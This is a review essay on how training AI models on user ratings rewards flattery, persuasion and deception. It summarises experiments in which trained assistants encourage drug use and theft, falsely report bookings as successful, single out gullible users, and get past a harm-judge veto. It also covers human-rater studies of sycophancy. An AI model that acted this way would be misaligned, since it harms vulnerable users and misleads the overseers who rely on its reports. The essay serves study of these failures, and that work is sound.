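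Avin and colleagues note that linear models also avoid the problem. The formula for the five replies is linear, so the table could give a score for every cut. The developer would still need to measure b, for example by asking users to write down what they want from a reply before they read it. A linear formula also cannot represent most of what makes persuasion work, such as an argument that has more effect on people who already trust the assistant.

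Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, is more hopeful about recommendation systems. He cites 2022 work by Micah Carroll and others, who showed that under certain assumptions one can infer users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour over many interactions, and use them to work out what the users would have clicked on if their opinions had stayed the same. This method needs a long record for each user, which recommenders have because users click or don't click on every post. An assistant whose users rate one message in a thousand lacks such a record.

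Farquhar and colleagues point out that path-specific effects are identifiable in a simulator, where a designer can give the same simulated user one reply, rewind, and then give another. But the simulator's builder has to decide how the user's reactions to the two replies are related, and experiments can't settle that choice. Two simulators, one for each of the populations above, would both match all the experimental data anyone could collect, yet the new reply would score 100% in one and 83% in the other.

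In that example, the path-specific score can also be bounded without guessing. Two thirds of users follow the default and one third follow the new reply, so between two thirds and all of them follow at least one. The score must therefore lie between 83% and 100%, which is enough to establish that the new reply does at least as well as the default. Farquhar and colleagues mention bounds of this kind as a possibility. Using them is the most honest of these options, but it helps with training only when the ranges for competing replies don't overlap much.

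Another approach is to divide the reply instead of the rater. *Mediation analysis* studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a version that replaces hypothetical interventions on the intermediate variable with interventions on other variables. For an assistant, this could mean treating the content of a reply and its tone as separate causes. A researcher could write a second version of a reply with the same content but no praise, give the two versions to different users, and compare the ratings. This avoids the impossible comparison between two states of one person. It should work well for flattery, because praise can usually be removed without changing the rest of the reply. Persuasion is harder to separate from content. For example, if the sentences that tell a user to count her working hours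 also change her mind about a plan, removing them leaves no explanation to rate.

The interventionist paper distinguishes such effects from the original ones, even where the formulas for estimating them agree, because they concern interventions on different variables. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) goes further and redefines path-specific effects so that a recanting witness no longer matters. A developer who trains on a substitute like this would get a usable number, but would still have to argue that it measures approval without manipulation.

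### Influence that survives the cut

If the developer trains on a good estimate of the path-specific score, the assistant has no incentive to change the user's standards, but it may still change them.

Armstrong and Gorman begin with a case where holding the player's ranking of weapons fixed works. A new player meets an expert who carries either a plain longsword or a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Both matches teach the same skill, so they differ only in how the player comes to rank the swords. Once the designers hold the ranking fixed, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword, and it gains nothing by showing off the expensive one. The method fails with the mace because the system never meets a player who has learned to use one but has kept the original ranking.

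Large datasets might contain a few such players, but Armstrong and Gorman doubt that this would help much. They imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The system would then base its treatment of all players on this one artist. For an assistant, the equivalent would be users who fully understood a persuasive reply but kept the same standards. These might be experts, or people testing the assistant for fun, and their ratings would determine how it talks to everyone else.

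Even a perfect estimate leaves some influence in place. Carey defines an *impact incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy moves a variable away from where a baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the agent gains from the change. In the graph, this requires only that the agent's decision affect both the variable and the reward. An instrumental control incentive also requires the variable to lie on a path from the decision to the reward. Carey's example of an impact incentive is a recommender whose persuasive videos are also the ones users prefer to click on before their preferences change.

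Flattery can work this way as well. Suppose the table had a sixth reply that agrees with what the woman already thinks about her plan and makes her more stubborn about it. This reply is excellent by her prior standards, with v = 0.7. With b and m both cut, it scores 0.55 and beats the honest critique. Training then rewards the reply only for suiting her as she already was, but it makes her more stubborn as a side effect.

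Carey also warns that an incentive can disappear because of how the modeller draws the graph. One example is a system that learns to estimate the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It has an incentive to shape its future surroundings if the modeller treats it as an agent pursuing reward, but not if the modeller treats it as an agent pursuing high estimates, because those surroundings then become a side effect. The system is the same in both cases, and its influence may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

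Detecting this influence is easier than determining how much approval results from it. Carey observes that an experiment can compare the whole distribution of users' opinions under two policies, without working out what any individual would have thought otherwise. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of its assistant and later survey their opinions. This would reveal some influence that a path-specific objective had left in place, though the survey could miss changes that cancel out across users. The measured difference would also include the effects of good teaching, so a penalty based on it would discourage good teaching as well as manipulation.

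### Whose standards should count

The cuts in the table evaluate a reply by the standards the user had before reading it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for AI systems that can change the people they serve. In its model, a person's cognitive state, θ, includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The designer therefore has to choose which state's reward function to use when evaluating each action.

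Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he did. Exposing him to one scores −100 by his original standards and 100 by the standards he has afterwards. If each action is scored by what Bob thinks of it at the time, as with clicks, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him gives a positive total over three or more steps. If every action is scored by Bob's final standards, even a single exposure gives a positive total. Carroll and colleagues place ordinary training on human feedback close to this second objective, because raters judge a response after it has influenced them.

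Judging by the person's initial state has the opposite fault. If a patient initially approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot that learns those preferences will encourage those patterns. Worse, if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers measured his preferences and later has second thoughts, the best policy by this standard is to draw him back into his old beliefs.

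Carroll and colleagues class the proposal by Farquhar and colleagues with objectives that use the standards people would have developed without the AI. These objectives let a person change, but they forgo the chance to help anyone do better than they would have done alone, which is why the true explanation scored 0.30. They can also lead a system to push people into things they will regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Without the AI, he would never try it and would keep longing for it, so a system that judges by those standards will talk him into becoming a poet.

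A more attractive choice is the user's informed view. If an informed user credits the explanation but not the persuasion for changing her mind, and the mood effect is also removed, the explanation scores 0.55, the critique 0.50, and the rest 0.30 or less. Hindsight feedback, in which people rate a reply after learning its consequences, is one way to approximate this view. The later rating is better only if something other than the assistant has informed it. After a month of deliveries, the woman will have seen the courier's invoices, whatever the assistant told her. But if she has also talked to the assistant every day, it has had thirty chances to explain the losses away.

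Some questions will also never be settled by a later fact such as an invoice, including how much risk she should accept for the sake of work she enjoys. Carroll and colleagues do not object in principle to choosing one privileged set of standards, but they stress that the choice is a moral one. The choice is easy for the courier's prices, where being informed means knowing what the courier charges. For her attitude to risk, someone would have to decide which of the people she might become is the informed one.

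Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is meant to avoid that decision. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person that the system could bring about considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. The designer then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy improves on for one version without being worse for another. This permits influence that every version would welcome, but it also gives each version a veto. Suppose persuasion could turn the woman into someone who thinks that only timid people count their costs, and who would rather hear nothing than be told to count them. That version of her could veto both the critique and the true explanation. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings the only policy left would be to do nothing.

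## Experiments with simulated users

Causal theory can show when an assistant would gain by influencing its rater, but not whether training would teach it to do so. Testing this on real people would mean repeatedly retraining an assistant on their ratings and seeing whether it harmed them. Williams and colleagues had language models play the users instead, which also let the researchers decide which users could be manipulated and how.

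### The training loop

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Each round of further training had four steps:

1. The assistant talks to thousands of simulated users. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the openings in advance, about 128,000 in all, so no opening came up twice in a run.
2. A feedback model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. In most settings this was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
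3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest are dropped, since most real conversations get no rating either.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The new version of the assistant then goes back to step 1.

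Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Training could easily have missed this behaviour, because it can only reinforce replies that the assistant happens to write, and the original assistant almost never wrote harmful ones, except sometimes when users asked whether to do something risky. The team saw the same thing with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. A simpler algorithm that learns only from the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly.

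### Four settings

In the first experiments, every user was gameable. The table gives the average rating from simulated users before and after training in each setting.

| Setting | What the assistant learned | Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | To encourage drug use, theft and violence | Flattery | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | To hide failed bookings | Deception, some persuasion | 2.9 | 8.3 |
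| Advice on actions | To play down risks | Persuasion | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | To agree with any opinion | Flattery | 6.8 | 9.6 |

These numbers measure approval. To measure harm, the team mostly used another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, as a judge. Harm rose in all four settings.

In the therapy-talk setting, a chef who is nervous about a critic's visit considers taking heroin again, and the trained assistant calls a small hit a great idea. A pharmacist with a lottery habit thinks about stealing medicine to sell, and the assistant praises the plan and explains how to hide it. Both users already wanted permission, so these replies are flattery, though the word sounds too mild. In the political setting, the assistant likewise agrees enthusiastically with a user who hints that violence is sometimes necessary, and it praises Stalin.

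In the booking setting, users tend to give a bad rating if they hear that the tool failed. The assistant learned to claim success, carry on as though nothing had happened, or persuade users not to take the trip.

Simulated users who ask for advice are undecided about whether to do something. One is tempted to skip a dose of the medication that protects a transplanted organ, and the assistant replies that missing a single dose surely won't matter. A separate model then estimates how likely the user is to go ahead. Going ahead leads to better ratings later in the conversation, and the assistant learned to encourage it, partly by leaving out the risks.

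A path-specific objective would help in some of these settings, but it would do little about the flattery in therapy talk and politics, where users already want agreement. In the booking setting, a false claim of success would get less reward if the default response reported the error. Advice on actions is the easiest case because the user's decision is simulated separately. A developer could have the simulated user decide as they would have after the default response, so encouragement would no longer increase reward later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues didn't try this. They cite the proposal by Farquhar and colleagues among several that they doubt are sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

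Some of the behaviour carried over to settings the assistant had never trained on. After training only on advice about actions, it consistently lied about bookings, and its average rating for bookings rose from 2.9 to 7.7. Training on therapy talk raised the political rating to 9.6, as high as training on politics did. A developer who used ratings only from conversations on safe-looking topics couldn't assume the effects would be limited to those topics.

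### When only 2% of users are gameable

Many people who ask for help with an addiction would be appalled to get permission to relapse, so the team divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. Gameable users gave high ratings to replies that validated their harmful wishes, while the others gave high ratings to replies that were kind but set boundaries. The assistant also received a short memory of each user, including character traits. Gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others were independent.

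Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harm with that group and behaved well with everyone else. The team showed this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. The first Mateo is willing to explore the causes of his anger, and the assistant offers to help. The second believes the chatbot is infallible, and the assistant tells him to yell more often and with more passion.

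The ratings show why it pays to tell users apart. The assistant trained only on gameable users got 8.6 from them but just 1.4 from the others. The original assistant got 4.3 and 6.8. If a share p of users is gameable, encouraging everyone beats the original behaviour only when

**8.6p + 1.4(1 − p) > 4.3p + 6.8(1 − p)**

which requires p to be above about 55%. At 2%, encouraging everyone would be a terrible strategy. Encouraging only the gameable users pays at any share, provided that the assistant can recognise them.

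A developer would notice little of this in the average rating. After the 2% run, gameable users gave an average of 6.5 and the others 7.1. The average across all users rose from about 6.7 to 7.1, and almost nine tenths of that rise came from users who were not gameable, because the same training that taught the assistant harmful behavior also taught it to serve them slightly better.

Standard tests didn't detect the problem either. One sycophancy test asks quiz questions and measures how far the assistant's accuracy shifts when the user suggests an answer. The original assistant scored 0.14, where higher is worse, and the assistant from the 2% run scored 0.13. Its toxicity score fell from 0.12 to 0.10. When all therapy-talk users were gameable, the sycophancy score rose only to 0.21 and the toxicity score to 0.18. The test questions contain no memory of a gullible user, so they don't trigger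 the behaviour. In reply to a reader, Williams and colleagues guessed that scores would be much worse if the test prompts included character traits like gullibility.

In follow-up experiments with half the users gameable, the team replaced the label "gullible" with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned to target red-lovers even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. The team then removed the memory and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, or identical. Given a second turn of conversation, the assistant gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users. It also gave them to 20% of the others, who never rewarded such replies, because it could not reliably tell the two groups apart.

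Williams and colleagues suspect that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris, and it could similarly learn to target a very small minority of users who supplied enough ratings. This is plausible, and worrying for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, but the experiments didn't vary the number and the share separately.

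### Safety data and vetoes

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of annotator feedback on harmful and harmless replies. Even at 75% of the training data, this material reduced the harm only slightly in some settings, though it did improve test results. An assistant trained on therapy conversations and safety data scored 0.06 on the quiz-based sycophancy test and 0.04 on toxicity, well below the original assistant's scores, but still encouraged users to harm themselves. A developer relying on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

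The second remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation that would have counted as a thumbs-up and removed it if the assistant had behaved harmfully. The team tried a plain prompt, a longer list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, as well as using vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Each helped in some cases, but none was clearly best.

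They failed for different reasons. In therapy talk and politics, the judge recognised most harmful replies, yet the assistant still learned to write them. By the end of training in therapy talk, the judge was vetoing nearly every conversation. Williams and colleagues think that slightly more indulgent replies still got better ratings among those that passed, and that the assistant extrapolated from this pattern to replies far worse than any it had trained on. If they are right, removing every harmful example from the data is not enough, and the ratings of the harmless examples must also not favour those that lean toward harm.

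In the booking setting, the judge could see the tool's error message, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The veto stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. In one example, a user wants a pass for a film festival but is a little worried about the subtitles. When the booking tool fails, the assistant doesn't mention the failure, agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests starting with a shorter film or a trailer. The judge often let such replies through. Users are also less likely to discover this kind of deception than a false confirmation, which is exposed when they arrive at the festival without a ticket.

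In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about these experiments, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. The veto removes one way of earning an undeserved rating but leaves the incentive in place, so the model learns another. This is the best experimental argument for an objective that removes the incentive itself.

The trained models' written reasoning was a poor guide to what they were doing. When the team asked them to reason in writing before answering, they occasionally stated a plan to exploit the user, but much more often they argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, the prompt included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully from taking methamphetamine. The model concluded that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. Training had never involved written reasoning, so the distortion came from rewarding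 the replies alone.

### When users hide what they want

In the 2% run, the assistant could learn from the memory whom to flatter. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the assistant can't tell whom to flatter. It used the training environment from *RLVER* (2025), in which simulated users talk through a personal problem and the assistant is rewarded according to how they feel at the end. About a quarter of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues set this share at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant about the size of the Llama model, on each mixture.

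They tested the assistant on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Before training, the assistant told 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate at 34–36%. Each ten-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by about 3 percentage points according to one judge model and 4 according to another. Both judges agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 150 replies.

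The assistant might have become worse at recognising who was at fault, or it might have recognised fault as well as before and lowered its bar for endorsing people. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of blameless posters whom the assistant endorses, F the share of at-fault posters, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

**discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

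**bar for endorsing: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

The original assistant endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, so d′ was about 0.7. By the first judge's labels, increasing the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by only 0.12. These changes imply that the assistant then endorsed roughly 79% of blameless posters and 49% of at-fault ones, so it still distinguished the two groups but endorsed both more often.

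Endorsement of at-fault posters rose even when their posts ended with a request to say directly if they were in the wrong. Averaged over the runs with 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers, it rose by 11 points with this request and 13 points without it.

When Zhang and colleagues let the assistant see each user's goal during training, it targeted users much as it had in the 2% run. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter than the original assistant toward at-fault posters with other goals.

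In the later experiment, a minority of users was enough to change how the assistant treated everyone, whereas the therapy-talk ratings would have required a majority. The difference between hidden and visible goals doesn't fully explain this. Flattering the wrong person likely also lost the assistant less reward in the later experiment. In therapy talk, users who weren't gameable rated validation 1.4. In the later experiment, the assistant rarely challenged anyone during training, so users who might have preferred a challenge seldom had the chance to reward one.

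The problem persisted when Zhang and colleagues replaced the score based on the user's emotion with a rating from a model that read the whole conversation but didn't know what the user wanted. For at-fault posters who had asked for honesty, the gap between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none shrank only from 17 points to 13. The rater could still see how pleased the user was, so an outside rater that reads the user's reactions may pick up the user's bias.

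A path-specific objective would not help much here either, since these users wanted validation from the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the mix of users or adding some who reward being challenged. They also tried penalties for endorsement, but results varied too much between runs for them to recommend any.

As in the earlier experiments, standard sycophancy tests showed little change. The trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, while their endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. The team also examined six usable models that others had released after similar training for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six endorsed them more often than the models they came from did, and in the most extreme case the rate rose from 30% to 64%. However, these models differ from their originals in many ways, and one of the two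 the team had singled out in advance didn't clearly show the effect.

### What the simulations assume

Williams and colleagues built the gameable ratings into the simulation by instructing their feedback model to play someone who rewards validation. The experiments therefore can't show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to advice to take heroin, but they do show that training will teach a model to find and exploit such people if they exist. The team says this too, and acknowledges that some settings are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails.

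The main defence of these experiments is the 2% result. It requires only a few real users to give ratings like these, so it is a good answer to the objection that most people are sensible. But the simulated minority was unusually consistent, rewarding validation every time and nothing else, whereas a real user might reward it one day and regret it the next. Real ratings are also much rarer, and an assistant would need more of them to learn the same pattern, although a popular assistant would have far more users to learn from.

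Simulated users may also be too easy to influence. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real people's conversations with models to simulated versions of those conversations. The model was more sycophantic than the real people, but the simulated users were more sycophantic than the model, starting from their first response to it and increasingly so as the conversation continued. This casts the most doubt on the settings where the user must accept a suggestion, such as skipping a dose or giving up on a film festival. It matters less for therapy talk, where the user rates a single reply.

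The choice of simulator can affect the outcome in ways that are hard to predict. *RLVER* reports that a more demanding simulated user produced consistently worse assistants than the standard one. Zhang and colleagues used only one family of simulators and tested only judgements about personal quarrels.

Both studies trained small models from 2024. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their own test of part of this was inconclusive. They trained on conversations of up to ten turns, which should give an assistant more room to influence the user, but the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm over one or two turns. A current assistant would probably be better at spotting a gameable user. It would also start with more thorough safety training and learn from several other rewards along with approval. Neither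 study measured how much weight approval needs among those rewards before the harmful behaviour appears.

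## Studies of human raters

Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded flattery because the researchers had instructed them to. To find out whether real people reward it, researchers have examined existing comparisons by annotators and users, and have asked people to rate misleading or flattering replies.

### Convincing wrong answers

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed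 that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

The team then tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they were judging replies to someone else's misconception, so a false reply could only persuade them without flattering them.

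In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training on approval affects raters' mistakes. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

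After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. With a different reward model, trained on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, the share of wrong outputs accepted rose from 30% to 48%, and the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31% to 46%. The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

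The question-answering model learned to invent relevant-sounding statistics and to quote the passage selectively. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, much like those people write when checking code, and learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flaws in the reward were responsible.

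A path-specific objective would give no credit for convincing evaluators with an invented statistic, but also none for doing so with a real quotation from a page they had no time to read.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The evaluators in these experiments had no personal stake in the answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States who had such a stake or imagined that they had one. The team registered its hypotheses and analyses in advance.

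In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an AI model that either affirmed what they had done or did not.

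The table shows the estimated effect of a reply that took the participant's side, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
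| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The replies that made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise also got better ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

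Participants rated a reply more highly if they believed a person had written it, but they were still influenced by replies they believed came from an AI. A warm tone made no significant difference to their judgement of the quarrel. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly influenced, and many described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments show that one reply can change both the rater's state and the rating, but not how much of the change in the rating comes from the change in state. A participant who hoped to hear that he was right could rate the affirming reply highly without changing his mind, in which case flattery would be working through the direct arrow. The first experiment produced the largest change in belief but not the largest change in rated quality. Three experiments are too few to settle the matter, but this gives some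 reason to doubt that the higher ratings came mainly from changed beliefs. If they did not, a path-specific objective would leave much of the advantage of flattery in place.

Cheng and colleagues also compared approval only with disapproval. They had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as affirming. The difference in ratings could therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of praise. The distinction matters for psychology but hardly at all for training, because a reward model would learn to score the affirming reply higher in either case.

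We can judge whether the affirmation was undeserved in the imagined quarrels if we accept the verdict of Reddit readers. There was no such verdict for the real conflicts, and some of the participants may have been right. Participants also gave all their ratings right after the exchange, before anyone could see the results of following the advice.

### Users judging their own conversations

Annotators and users may differ in how much they like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three datasets of human choices between replies. In Anthropic's dataset, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask two models their own questions and vote for the better answer. In Community Alignment, which was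 collected for a project on differences in values, annotators from five countries chose among four replies.

The team used a language model to rate how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's ratings of inappropriate agreement matched those of human judges about 92% of the time. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

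| Claims by the user | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and much of it was for agreement that was warranted. This counts against the simple account that people reward any reply that agrees with them. But voters on Chatbot Arena, the source closest to user feedback, strongly favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims. Their preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while among Anthropic's crowdworkers it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9.

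One would expect this if people are more forgiving of their own bad behaviour than of a stranger's, but it isn't proof, because the three groups judged different questions and different models' replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions also matter, since Arena voters pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment may prompt annotators to think about values.

Users don't always like being flattered, at least when they notice it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, noted that none of the measurements of sycophancy they reviewed tested how people perceive it. Some evidence comes from the 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Some users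 were irritated by replies that opened with praise and wished the model would just answer. One user running a startup deliberately proposed weak ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it didn't. Others put the same question to a competing model. But people dealing with trauma or isolation sometimes sought affirmation and valued it.

Noshin and colleagues found these discussions by searching for words related to flattery, so their data can't show what share of users dislike it. Still, if users disapprove of obvious flattery and approve of subtle flattery, training on their ratings will favour the subtle kind. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study called the affirming models objective, so they would not have marked the models down for flattery.

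### States that the reply did not cause

A rater's state can also bias ratings when the reply has nothing to do with it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators who work for long periods under stress may come to prefer different replies, for instance more comforting ones. They adapt the rule that reward models use, so that the score r depends on the annotator's state s as well as on the reply:

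**P(A preferred to B in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, s) − r(B, s)))**

The reward model isn't given the annotator's state s, so it learns from the average across states. Suppose rested annotators choose a comforting reply over a blunt one 40% of the time, and strained annotators choose it 70% of the time. If half the annotators are strained, the average is 55%, and the reward model will score the comforting reply higher. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions only makes the 55% more precise. Random good and bad days would largely cancel out, but strain that most annotators share does not. Checking whether annotators agree with each other won't reveal shared strain, since they may all have shifted in the same direction.

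Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis with five predictions and describe an audit of publicly available models to test it, but they have not shown that the bias exists. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with much less about people who compare replies.

If the bias exists, a path-specific objective would not remove it, because a strained annotator would have been just as strained after the default response. Users could also share a bias of this kind. People who ask an assistant about a quarrel are often still angry about it, and their anger affects their rating whichever reply they get.

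### What only the user knows

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models fixed more faults in real conversations when they could see the user's complaint. This is still the best evidence that user feedback contains information developers can't easily get elsewhere.

An AI judge often failed to recognise the improvement, so it did not reliably provide the same information at a lower cost. When only the revision made with feedback solved the problem, the judge chose it in 54% of cases for the small model and 34% for the large one.

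Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that a model that can't find an error on its own also has trouble recognizing that someone else has fixed it. They tested this on planted errors by having the large model judge pairs of the small model's revisions. The large model picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error without help, and 72% when it had needed feedback. The revisions made without feedback also contained more style changes, which the judge seemed to favor.

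There are three reasons to be careful with the results from real conversations. They cover only written complaints, because the team discarded all praise. The team also used a model to filter out complaints that reflected one user's taste or circumstances, which left slightly less than half of the complaints. Finally, the scoring model agreed with a human check much less on the real conversations than on the planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

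A more basic difficulty is the definition of a fix. For real conversations, the scoring model checked whether the revision did what the complaint asked, which favors a model that has read the complaint. Worse, if the user was mistaken, a revision that gave in to the mistake could count as a success, and giving in to mistaken users is a form of sycophancy. The filter should have removed some of these cases, but probably not all. The planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers knew what was wrong, but a model that also knew the errors wrote the feedback.

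Liu and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic view of such feedback, and part of the disagreement seems to come from how they evaluated it. They compared answers that a stronger model had rewritten using the user's complaint with answers it had written from scratch. A reward model given only the original request preferred the rewritten answer 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, this rose to 48%. This supports Don-Yehiya and colleagues' argument that an evaluator not told what the user wanted will underrate an answer that supplies it, but even with the complaint, the rewritten answers did no better than the ones written from scratch.

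Liu and colleagues also trained models on the new answers, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not. On short questions, a small model, Mistral-7B, scored 6.3 after training on answers rewritten with feedback and 5.8 after training on answers to the same prompts written from scratch. On long and complex questions, it scored only 32 with the rewritten answers, against 52 with the answers written from scratch. This may be because those questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

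Extracting the feedback also adds noise. Liu and colleagues had a language model sort users' messages into praise, complaints and everything else, and it was right only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations. A complaint can clearly help fix the answer it is about, but it is still unsettled whether training on many complaints improves answers to other people.

### Corrections, thumbs-down and thumbs-up

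A developer learns less from a button press than from a written complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured part of the difference by planting errors and varying how much the simulated feedback revealed. The figures are gains in the percentage of errors fixed, compared with no feedback.

| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Says only that the answer is wrong | +3 | +10 |
| Says what is wrong | +6 | +17 |
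| Says how to fix it | +9 | +32 |

The first row is close to a thumbs-down, and even that helped. But every answer in this test contained an error, so the feedback was always right. Real users also object to correct answers, and models can accept these objections too readily. When Sharma and colleagues had a simulated user say "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A developer who treats every thumbs-down as proof of an error risks teaching the assistant to abandon correct answers.

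A thumbs-up gives no sign that a reply has a fault. The nearest equivalent in Liu and colleagues' data is written praise, which was rare. In the Chatbot Arena conversations, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety training, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. When the team trained two small models toward replies that users had praised and away from those they had complained about, one model improved, while the other changed little on short questions and got worse on long ones.

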